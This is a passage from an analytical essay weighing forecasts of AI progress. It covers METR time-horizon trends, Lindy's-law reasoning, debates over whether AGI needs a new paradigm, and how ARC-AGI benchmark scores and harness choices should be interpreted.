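Ge and colleagues draw a very different curve from METR's through the same points, partly because the two fits measure error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so doubling the value for GPT-2 matters as much as doubling the value for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimize the error in the horizon itself, so an error of two seconds for GPT-2 is negligible beside an error of ten minutes for a recent model, and the latest few points largely determine the curve. A sigmoid also has an extra parameter, its ceiling,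 which the data barely constrain until growth begins to slow. Well before the inflection point, one can double the ceiling, shift the inflection point later, and leave the visible part of the curve almost unchanged. METR gives this instability as a reason for not fitting an S-curve.

METR's exponential fits well, with an R² of 0.98, but the values run from seconds to hours. Over a range that wide, a straight line on a logarithmic scale can fit closely even if the growth rate has changed. The estimates of threefold and tenfold annual growth suggest that it did.

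Ge and colleagues also proposed a two-part model that multiplies an AI system's base ability by a factor for its training in step-by-step reasoning. Each part follows its own S-curve, with an estimated inflection point of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth stayed steady because one technology took over as another slowed, and that steady growth will end unless there is a further breakthrough.

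They also proved that a product of several staggered S-curves grows exponentially, then more slowly as each component levels off, and finally stops. In that simplified version the percentage growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's data show it rising after 2024. The two-part model allows growth to speed up when models trained to reason appear, because its reasoning factor applies only to them. The explanation therefore depends on new components arriving, but the model does not predict when they will.

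The two-part model fits METR's data better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 204 against 340, but it has more parameters, and Ge and colleagues say the comparison is not rigorous. When they replaced both S-curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875, even though that version can match METR's curve by making the contribution of reasoning negligible. In a rigorous comparison, its error should therefore have been no higher than METR's. The likely explanation is that they fitted their own models to success on individual tasks but METR's curve to the logarithms of the horizons.

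The paper's stated goal is "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and it says that continued exponential growth remains plausible. In its conclusion, it makes the stronger claim that growth is "plateauing or possibly linear" rather than exponential. Later models bear differently on these two claims.

Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Opus 4.6, whose horizon is more than three times the ceiling of the simple S-curve. The new tasks explain little of that gap. They raised GPT-5's horizon by 56%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion would bring it only to about five hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 started at six hours, so that model alone is weaker evidence than it seems from its headline figure. But Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, so the simple S-curve failed.

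METR's older exponential forecast was also too low. It starts from GPT-5's 214 minutes and doubles every seven months, which gives about 6.5 hours by February 2026. The two-part model was too low as well, because its forecast was nearly the same until about July 2026. After July, the two-part model predicts that growth will level off, but this is harder to check because METR's original series stopped in May. METR's November update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a general plateau, but its new tasks do not continue the old series.

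The narrower claim that these fits are fragile still holds. A fit that people could reasonably defend in February was badly wrong within weeks, and the rival exponential was wrong in the same direction. Results over those few months favored proponents over skeptics, but neither curve gave a reliable forecast.

Some people had been just as quick to dismiss a faster forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. After GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the scenario and could not see any model managing an eightfold jump that year. Naam puts Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the scenario was off by only a few months on METR's scale. However, Naam thinks that scale overstates performance on real research tasks by a factor of more than 100.

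### What a better fit changes

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation between time and difficulty from the data, and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Outside that range METR's assumption is roughly right.

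Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new estimates differ most from the old ones for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

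Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by fitting them to part of the data and predicting results on task families they had held back. The new estimates beat a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from the pooled results.

The reanalysis does not challenge the exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's points. The straight line on the chart may therefore describe steady growth in software ability better than it describes growth in the length of task an AI can do.

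Even if an AI's ability keeps rising at the same rate, a forecaster can't conclude that it will handle month-long tasks in 2027 without knowing how much harder those tasks are than day-long ones. METR's longest tasks take up to 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between length and difficulty should stay linear beyond them. If difficulty flattens out again, the horizon could jump, but if difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could nearly stop growing even though the AIs improved as steadily as before.

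### Alexander's argument

Alexander responded to predictions of a slowdown in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Written out, his argument runs as follows:

- Every exponential trend eventually flattens, but that fact gives no date.
- People who predict that a trend is about to flatten are often much too early.
- Someone who understands what drives a trend should forecast it from those causes.
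- Someone who does not should assume that it will last about as long again as it has lasted already.
- AI has been improving rapidly for about seven years, so the trend is unlikely to end in the next two.
- Anyone who says AI will never reach some particular level must therefore offer a model of the causes or explain why the default does not apply.

A skeptic can grant the opening premise. Alexander gives three examples for the claim about early predictions. The United Nations kept forecasting that falling birth rates would level off, energy forecasters kept expecting solar power's growth to slow, and Ge and colleagues drew their S-curve. He describes the S-curve as a prediction of the likely trajectory, which fits Ge and colleagues' conclusion but leaves out their stated aim.

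Three chosen failures show that such predictions can go wrong, but not how often. To find that out, someone would have to select many growing trends without knowing how they ended, then check what happened to each. A forecaster who extended Spain's economic growth in 2008 would have done badly. In another case, from Alexander's own essay, airspeed records rose through several generations of engines, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to build anything faster.

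His premise about causes is sound. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can predict when cases will peak. Alexander argues that forecasters can similarly estimate the growth of data centers, but that nobody knows why scaling laws hold or how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages. The default applies to whatever remains unexplained.

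### The arithmetic of Lindy's law

Alexander calls the default Lindy's law and explains it with two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and one that last erupted ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about them should expect a much longer wait at the first, because arriving just before the end of a 100,000-year gap would be a remarkable coincidence.

The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose a trend has lasted t years and will last T years in total. If we are observing it at a random moment in its life, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within d more years if T is less than t + d, or in other words if t/T is greater than t/(t + d). The probability of that is

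1 − t/(t + d) = d/(t + d).

The trend has lasted seven years, so the chance that it will end within the next two years is 2/9, or 22%, which is Alexander's figure. The chance reaches 50% when the years ahead (d) equal the years so far (t), so the median forecast is that the trend will last another seven years.

Alexander says he is assuming a Pareto distribution and admits he doesn't know what this means for AI. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a trend lasts at least d more years is (t/(t + d))^a, where a is called the shape. The formula above is the case a = 1. With a = 2, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%, which is nearly double the chance with a = 1. The law doesn't determine the shape, which depends on how common long trends were assumed to be before anyone looked at AI.

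The choice of a also affects how to read Alexander's claim that a process continues, on average, about as long as it already has. With a = 1, the claim can only be true of the median, because a few extremely long trends make the mean infinite. With a = 2, the mean remaining life is seven years, which fits the claim, but the median is only 2.9 years. His figure of 22% therefore requires reading "on average" as the median, as he does for the geysers.

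The starting date matters just as much. Alexander counts from 2019 but mentions 2017 as an alternative, which would lower the chance to 18%. He also says that the count should start when the trend last changed shape. By METR's measure, growth sped up around 2024, so the current pace was only about two years old when he wrote. By his rule, the chance that this pace ends within another two years is 50%. Both figures can be right, because the lower one is about whether AI keeps improving rapidly and the higher one is about whether it keeps improving at the recent rate.

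The trend could also end by speeding up, if AI automates AI research as some proponents expect. The 22% includes that possibility, so the chance of a slowdown is below 22%. But even if the trend continues, it may not lead to general intelligence within two years, or at all.

### Objections to the default

The formula assumes that we are observing AI at a random moment, but people write essays about a trend because it is booming. If trends attract attention mainly late in their growth, this one is more likely to end soon. Suppose people only start asking the question in the second half of a trend's life. Then t/T lies between ½ and 1, and the chance of an end within two years doubles to 44%. But AI might instead have attracted attention unusually early, because investors and researchers look for new technologies. The 22% estimate is therefore less trustworthy, but we can't tell whether it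 is too high or too low.

A stronger objection is that we know more than the visitor at the geyser, because we partly know the limits on money, chips, electricity and text. Alexander accepts this and reports that forecasters who model these inputs expect the current pace to be sustainable for another few years. But then the modeled estimate should carry more weight than Lindy's law, and the dispute is about how much of the trend depends on inputs that must soon grow more slowly.

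The LessWrong post that found tenfold annual growth forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute and developers can no longer scale it up so cheaply. This would slow the trend without ending it, because algorithms could still improve.

In its review of Anthropic, METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and, more tentatively, that no major obstacle lay ahead, which supports the proponents' case. But according to Infobae, METR also cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. The causes of the acceleration are also disputed. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, tighter budgets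 would slow progress considerably.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether progress is accelerating. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the report supports very short timelines, but he grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The evidence for acceleration beyond that jump comes from models Anthropic had not released.

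Skeptics also object that long gaps may separate one S-curve from the next. When skeptics raise the possibility of a ceiling, proponents often reply that a new method will take over when the old one levels off. That happened when training for reasoning added to the gains from pretraining, and the trend on METR's chart continued without a visible pause. But one smooth transition is weak evidence that the next will be smooth. Ge and colleagues likewise say that breakthroughs have been frequent in the past decade but that nothing guarantees they will stay so.

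Funding for AI was short during the "AI winters" of the 1970s and of the late 1980s and 1990s, but computer chess kept improving through them with little visible slowdown. Airspeed is a clearer warning that a trend can end, because speed itself stopped rising. Anyone using either case to forecast AI progress would have to show that AI resembles it in the relevant way. If progress now depends mainly on money, for example, losing investors could matter more than it did for chess programs, which kept benefiting from better computers built for other purposes.

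### Who has to prove what

Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who say that AI's abilities will never reach some particular level. That is fair, because "language models will level off below human ability" is a forecast, and the fact that all trends end does not support it. Ge and colleagues did what Alexander asks by proposing a mechanism and a date, whether or not their curves turn out to be right.

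Many skeptics claim only that the evidence doesn't establish, say, AGI by 2028. They aren't predicting a plateau, so they can point to gaps in the argument without supplying a rival model. But if they call AGI by 2028 impossible or even very unlikely, they are making a forecast, which needs evidence of its own.

A proponent who predicts AGI by a particular date must show more than that the trend will probably continue. They must also show that the measured ability represents general intelligence, that the trend would reach the level required for AGI by that date if it continued, and that nothing missing from METR's tasks will hold the systems back. Lindy's law supports none of these three premises. On Alexander's assumptions, it gives the trend only a 50% chance of lasting another seven years, so it does not favor continued growth over that period or a longer one.

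Both sides can shift the burden of proof unfairly by moving between these claims. A proponent might defend "AI will probably keep improving for two years" and then speak as if skeptics had to refute AGI by 2028. A skeptic might defend "nobody has shown that AGI is near" and then treat it as settled that AGI is far away. The chart is good evidence for the modest claim that software abilities are likely to keep rising in the near term. Anyone who infers an AGI date, or a ceiling below human ability, has to supply the rest of the argument.

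## Whether general intelligence needs a new paradigm

Claim (c) is that today's methods will lead to general intelligence with ordinary refinements. Many skeptics reply that general intelligence needs a new paradigm, meaning a family of methods with a different basic design. But people have classified the same inventions both as refinements and as new designs.

### What counts as a new paradigm

The hardest case is reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. Proponents count them as scaling, because they use the same kind of network and their performance also rises with compute. Some skeptics count them as proof that scaling alone failed, because companies turned to them when larger pretraining runs began to disappoint. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), recalls that the Wall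 Street Journal reported on OpenAI's trouble with pretraining the same day the company presented o3, a reasoning model that Chollet called a significant breakthrough on his benchmark. She sees some truth in both stories. Reasoning models undermine the idea that bigger pretraining runs are enough, but (c) doesn't depend on that idea.

Toner prefers the question "are we on a good branch of the tech tree?" to the question of whether general intelligence needs a new paradigm. She pictures possible technologies as a tree that researchers explore, and names the present branch after the generative pretrained transformer, the design behind GPT. Reasoning and agents lie further along the same branch. If the branch stops yielding progress, researchers will have to go back. The question then is how far, perhaps to a nearby fork or perhaps to a point before deep learning, the training of neural networks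 with many layers.

She gives arguments on both sides. Small and medium-sized improvements produced all the progress of the past 10 to 15 years, researchers at the companies think they have several new things to scale, and widely used products supply data for training their successors. On the other hand, models still invent facts, fail unpredictably and often miss their own mistakes. They can learn from a big training run and from the text of a single conversation, but they have no good way to learn from experience in between. Better training might gradually reduce the errors. This gap in learning is a stronger reason to suspect a dead end, because it results from how developers build these systems.

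Alexander draws a similar tree in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) and asks how recent a "common ancestor" AGI will share with language models. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. By his account, LeCun would go back to just before language models, and Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. Alexander treats the transformer, invented in 2017, as a revolution, but Toner calls it a big improvement on the previous design and not a paradigm shift.

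Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat agents as a separate paradigm and contrast them with scaling a single model. They derive a large advantage in data efficiency for systems that send each task to a specialist. The derivation assumes that tasks almost always reach the right specialist and that a single general model doesn't use the structure of its data, though a trained network may well use it. Their examples include Codex and Claude Code, which run on language models. A proponent of scaling could accept their whole conclusion and count it as support for (c).

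A more practical measure of how far a new system departs from earlier ones is how much of their technology developers can reuse. Developers built reasoning models using the network design, chips and even trained parameters of earlier language models. They might be able to reuse only the chips for a system that had to learn everything by acting in the physical world.

### Continual learning

A deployed language model has fixed parameters, so one conversation doesn't affect the next unless the software around the model saves something as text. The lack of continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training has ended, also worries people who favor scaling. Patel called this lack a "huge huge problem" in 2025, according to *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) from Transformer, a news site about AI. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he still expected AGI within a decade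 or two.

Developers could simply go on training a model after release, but new training tends to overwrite what the model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They reduce it by mixing old data with the new, or by freezing the main model and training a small set of added parameters. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark, covers all the options with one formula:

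(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s for whatever the agent stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, and e for new experience. The rule U turns the old state into the new one. In most current agents only s changes, and the dispute is about how much an agent can learn that way.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026) that notes cannot replace changes to a model's parameters. He imagines training a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks and unlimited space for notes. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it has to make sense of what it reads. Understanding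 eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and Byrnes thinks this takes more steps than one pass allows. He argues that because the parameters stay the same, the model starts each pass with no better grasp of the subject, and its own notes are only more text that it must understand within the same limit.

A commenter replied that writing a token carries the result of a full pass back to the first layer, so a long chain of notes allows any number of consecutive steps. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers can use. The commenter conceded that current models would fail the test and that the process might be very inefficient. Byrnes and the commenter disagree about whether any text could make a difficult new concept usable within one pass. Byrnes said that nobody had run the experiment.

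Ordinary work is a poor substitute for it. Another commenter pointed out that models can already do eight-hour programming tasks, which seem to require some learning along the way. Byrnes answered that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks by recombining what they already knew. That may be true, but one could say the same about almost any success on a familiar kind of task.

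The experiments of 2026 test whether an agent gets better at a particular set of related tasks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tests a small model on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. It scores each task before the model can learn from it, so any gain has to come from earlier tasks. Average success was 28.8% with no learning, 49.4% when the model could see records of its past attempts, and 51.6% when reinforcement learning also updated its parameters. With records alone, the model often skipped checking the current task, and the parameter updates partly corrected this.

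Most of the gain therefore came without changing the parameters, which supports the proponents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports a similar result. An agent with frozen parameters and an external memory succeeded 2.6 times as often as one that could only look things up in a fixed collection, and it solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. Its memory also helped other models.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found that leading systems often failed to reuse what they had learned from earlier tasks, and that systems built to manage memory did worse than those that simply kept the history in context. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of 600 levels. That score is weaker evidence about learning than it looks, because an agent must pass each level of a task to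 unlock the next, so one that fails the first level fails all five. None of these experiments comes close to Byrnes's test. Mirtaheri and colleagues, for example, used at most 44 tasks in a row, and none involved a new field of knowledge.

Proponents expected faster progress. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be satisfyingly solved in 2026. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". The tests published in October and November 2026 don't show a satisfying solution, though companies may have solutions they haven't published.

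Researchers are also changing how models are designed. Google's Titans adds a small memory module that updates its own parameters when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. He said a system that learned as people do would have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Sutton, who founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, is more hopeful about forgetting. He calls it "totally curable" on Sequoia Capital's podcast page about the company, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

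Byrnes could be right about frozen parameters without refuting (c). If developers can add a memory module to a language model, or include each year's experience in the next model's training, proponents will call that a refinement. Byrnes believes that language models won't reach AGI either way, but he says his post doesn't argue for that.

### A model of the physical world

LeCun objects that language models learn how people describe the world, whereas an intelligent agent has to predict what will happen if it acts. Video contains a huge number of unpredictable, unimportant details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun therefore wants systems that predict a simplified representation of what comes next and use it to plan.

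Proponents reply that video is one more kind of data. Toner lists images and sound among the things developers had only begun to scale, and Douglas expected robotics to improve much faster than people thought. A skeptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (November 2025), argues that AI still cannot learn from video as language models learn from text, despite years of research and plenty of data and compute. Toner's list shows what developers planned to try, and the essay reports that they had not succeeded by 2025. That lack of success doesn't show that transformers are the obstacle, because no other design had solved the problem either.

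LeCun's argument also assumes that general intelligence requires physical understanding. If AGI means matching people at work done on a computer, a system might qualify even if it couldn't load a dishwasher. A proponent of scaling who adopts this definition gives up any claim about physical work, at least until such a system designs better robots.

### Symbolic reasoning

Someone who understands addition can add numbers of any length, because the rule doesn't depend on which digits appear. Marcus doubts that neural networks learn rules in this general form. He thinks they learn patterns that resemble the rule on familiar inputs, so they become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

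Developers can easily remedy a model's arithmetic errors by having it write a short program, which the harness can run with perfect reliability. Marcus regards this as symbolic AI and a concession to his view. If he is right, researchers had to go back only a short way on Toner's tree and have already done so, which gives little reason to expect a long delay.

To show that AGI is still far off, Marcus also needs the premise that larger language models will keep making frequent mistakes when they decide which rules fit a situation and express the situation in code. A program follows its rules exactly, but it depends on the model for this step, so adding conventional software won't be enough if the mistakes persist. Proponents expect them to become rarer with training, even if they agree with Marcus that language models need symbolic tools.

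### Learning from few examples

Chollet's objection is about efficiency, since he regards intelligence as the ability to pick up new skills quickly. That ability differs from continual learning, because a system might retain everything it learned but need a thousand demonstrations of each task, or learn a task from one demonstration and forget it by the next day.

The forum essay estimates that people learn the video game StarCraft II more than 2,500 times faster than DeepMind's AlphaStar did. AlphaStar studied recordings of people playing and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. The essay generously assumes that a human professional plays 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years in total. Top players may also have learned to beat AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly, while its own skills did not improve.

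The comparison leaves out the years a new player has already spent learning to see, plan and play other games, whereas AlphaStar had only StarCraft to learn from. Language models, too, can pick up some tasks from a few examples in a prompt once they have been pretrained on enormous amounts of text. So the size of the gap depends on whether earlier learning is counted. Skeptics can respond that even the models' initial learning is far too slow. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's site, gives the example of a four-month-old baby who will learn to speak without downloading Wikipedia.

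Inefficiency matters less when a company can train one model and copy it. If a skill stays the same for years, even a 2,500-fold disadvantage may be acceptable, because a million copies can use the result. Inefficiency is a bigger problem where examples are scarce. The forum essay mentions psychotherapy, which therapists rarely record, and business deals made in private. More compute cannot supply those examples, so a proponent of scaling has to argue that skills from other fields will carry over or that agents will learn on the job.

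The essay is less convincing on compute. It cites Ord's estimate of the electricity needed to repeat the growth in reinforcement learning, then says users might not notice the improvement. But Ord's estimate was for a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which users did notice.

### How long a new paradigm might take

The forum essayist put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000, and later put the chance by the end of 2034 below 1 in 5,000. These figures depend on when researchers will make the missing discoveries, but the essayist admits in a footnote that "we have no idea" when they will solve learning from video. That admission is incompatible with near certainty that the discovery is more than seven years away.

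Alexander's essay makes a general argument against such confidence. The transformer was nine years old in 2026. By Lindy's law, the chance of another discovery as important within *d* years is *d*/(9 + *d*), which reaches 25% after three years. For a discovery as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. So even someone convinced that AGI needs a new paradigm should allow a 25% chance that it will appear by about 2029, or by about 2031 if it must be as important as deep learning.

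This is a good reply to people who treat "AGI needs a new paradigm" as a reason not to worry about AGI. It also implies a 75% chance that the discovery will take longer, so skeptics who merely consider AGI before 2030 unlikely can accept the argument. The date depends on how people classify inventions. If the transformer was only an improvement, as Toner thinks, the last revolution was deep learning, and the three-year figure no longer applies.

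Alexander says that growing numbers of researchers usually offset the increasing difficulty of discoveries, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. But the gaps in his list shrink from 43 years, between the multilayer network of 1967 and modern deep learning, to seven, five and then two years. If discoveries came at random with an average gap of 43 years, the chance of one would reach 25% after about 12 years. With an average gap of seven years, it would reach 25% after about two years. The list also omits advances such as backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's parameters, popularized in 1986. Recent gaps may look short partly because people remember smaller advances when they are recent.

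He also assumes that one discovery will be enough. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, another forum post, lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. If two of them needed separate discoveries as large as the transformer, and each discovery had an independent 25% chance of being made within three years, the chance of both would be about 6%. But the problems overlap, so a method that learned efficiently from experience might solve several at once, and some of the problems may need only modest advances.

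Alexander's next premise is that developers could quickly apply existing compute to the new method. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to building up scale, which companies have now done. There is some precedent for this, since deep learning took off on graphics chips designed for video games. But a robot that learns by handling real objects has to wait for them to move, however much compute is available. A model whose parameters change for each customer is also harder to serve than one shared by millions, though keeping each customer's changes in a small set of added parameters would make this easier.

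Finally, Alexander expects progress to resume where language models stop and to continue at the same rate. If scaling stalled, he thinks, companies would spend a few months trying out ideas they already had. But he says they won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling works. If he is right, nobody will have tested those ideas at full size by the time scaling stalls. HOPE, the model Google built with Nested Learning, has at most 1.3 billion parameters. The roboticist Chris Paxton considered it far from useful on anything beyond toy tasks.

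How quickly progress resumes probably depends on how much of the existing work researchers have to redo. Reasoning models were built from trained language models, so they kept those models' abilities. An improved memory could be added the same way. A design that could not reuse existing parameters would first have to catch up with current models, and companies would probably not adopt it until it had. Alexander's premises are therefore more plausible for a small change of direction than for a revolution on the scale of deep learning.

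### What would show that an ability is out of reach

A language model's current failure at a task would be better evidence of a permanent limit if performance stayed flat while compute and training methods improved a great deal. The evidence would be stronger still if a rival design succeeded at the task with similar resources, because that would rule out the possibility that the task is hard for every system.

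Proponents who expect AGI by 2030 should expect clear progress on each ability by about the end of 2028. The following results at that date would count heavily against them:

| Ability | Test | Result that would favor skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Give a model textbooks from a field absent from its training, and ask for results that go beyond them | It makes no progress, even with unlimited notes and updates to its parameters |
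| Physical world model | Train a language-based system and one of LeCun's type on the same video and robot data, then test both in unfamiliar homes | LeCun's type does much better, and the gap doesn't shrink as both grow |
| Symbolic reasoning | Have a model apply newly invented rules to very long inputs, with notes but no code | Its error rate per step has stopped falling from one generation of models to the next |
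| Learning from few examples | Have a model and human beginners learn a newly invented game | It needs hundreds of times as many games as they do, and the ratio isn't falling |

If a model succeeded with notes alone, that would refute Byrnes on continual learning. If it succeeded only after updates to its parameters, he would be right about notes, but proponents could still defend (c). Filtering linear algebra out of the training data would be difficult, because much of physics, statistics and computer science depends on it. After training a model, researchers could instead invent a small branch of mathematics whose concepts build on one another as matrices and eigenvectors do.

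## What test results and failures show

A test can settle an argument only if both camps agree on what a pass or a failure would mean. Proponents of scaling often treat a high score as proof of an ability, while skeptics often treat a striking failure as proof that it is missing. Both inferences depend on premises that people rarely state.

### Two inferences and their premises

Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of programming problems. To conclude that it can program, we have to assume that:

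- The test measures programming ability and not something easier that happens to earn points. Psychologists call this property construct validity.
- The model did not see the problems or their answers during training. If it did, the test is contaminated.
- The skill carries over from test problems to real work.

Now suppose the model solves none of them. To conclude that it cannot program, we have to assume that:

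- The format of the test, a limit on the length of answers or a missing tool did not cause the failure.
- People who have the ability would not fail in the same way.

Someone who cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers without paper may still understand multiplication, so failing that test would show little about their grasp of arithmetic. Disputes over three benchmarks show that these premises often fail.

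### ARC-AGI, a skeptic's benchmark

Chollet released the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 and designed it to make memorization useless. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the rules require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. ARC Prize, the nonprofit Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, bases official scores on tasks it keeps private.

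The first version of ARC did not fully measure what Chollet wanted. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entries to a 2020 competition together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by searching through huge numbers of candidate rules. Four competitions also reused the same 100 private tasks and returned about 10,000 scores to entrants, and each score could reveal a little about the tasks. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most tasks needed only one or two steps of reasoning.

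Language models still did badly on it for years. Developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score by any system was about 34%. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at about $20,000 per task. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

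ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with tasks that combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. The public version of o3 had scored 53% on the first benchmark but scored 3.0% on the second, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. People also found the new tasks harder. Two testers had scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks, while volunteers solved 66% of the ARC-AGI-2 test grids they attempted. But o3's score fell nearly to zero, so its earlier success had reflected a much narrower skill than the ability to work out unfamiliar rules.

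OpenAI's later models soon made up the difference. The GPT-5 scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the blogger Alberto.

| OpenAI model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | spring 2025 | 53% | 3.0% | – |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 65.7% | 9.9% | – |
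| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | – | – | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | over 90% | over 90% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | – | 62.7% |

ARC Prize suspects that developers, intentionally or not, overfitted their models to the first two versions of its benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this could happen without anyone seeing a private task. A model generates new puzzles of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few private tasks are unfamiliar to the model.

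As evidence, the paper cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as plain numbers. The reasoning used "green" for 3 and "magenta" for 6, which matches the benchmark's color code, although the prompt did not mention colors or ARC-AGI. This strongly suggests that the training data included ARC puzzles, but it does not show how much those puzzles raised the score. ARC Prize itself publishes a set of tasks for training.

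### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of games on a 64 by 64 grid. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. ARC Prize deliberately made the 110 private games different from the 25 public ones.

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them completed it. The claim therefore means that some untrained people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

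The score for each level a model completes is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, roughly the number taken by the middle-ranked person among those who completed the level. Later levels count for more. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, so ARC Prize has since made human performance easier to match.

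Because the score squares the ratio of human to model actions, a model that completes every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores only 25%. A model that finished every level with about 3.6 times the human number of actions would score about 7.8%, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score therefore doesn't show that it solved fewer than one game in ten, as Alberto took it to mean. To know how many games a model can solve, readers also need its completion rate.

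### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported headline scores for Astra of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra scored higher with the adapter, and the run cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

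The gap between the two scores bears on the premise that the format did not cause the failure. The higher score shows that most of the shortfall came from Astra losing its earlier reasoning, whereas a skeptic who saw only the lower score could conclude that Astra was unable to work out many of the games. ARC Prize's human testers kept their memories between moves, so the adapter is closer to their conditions in this respect. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed by deciding for itself what to write down.

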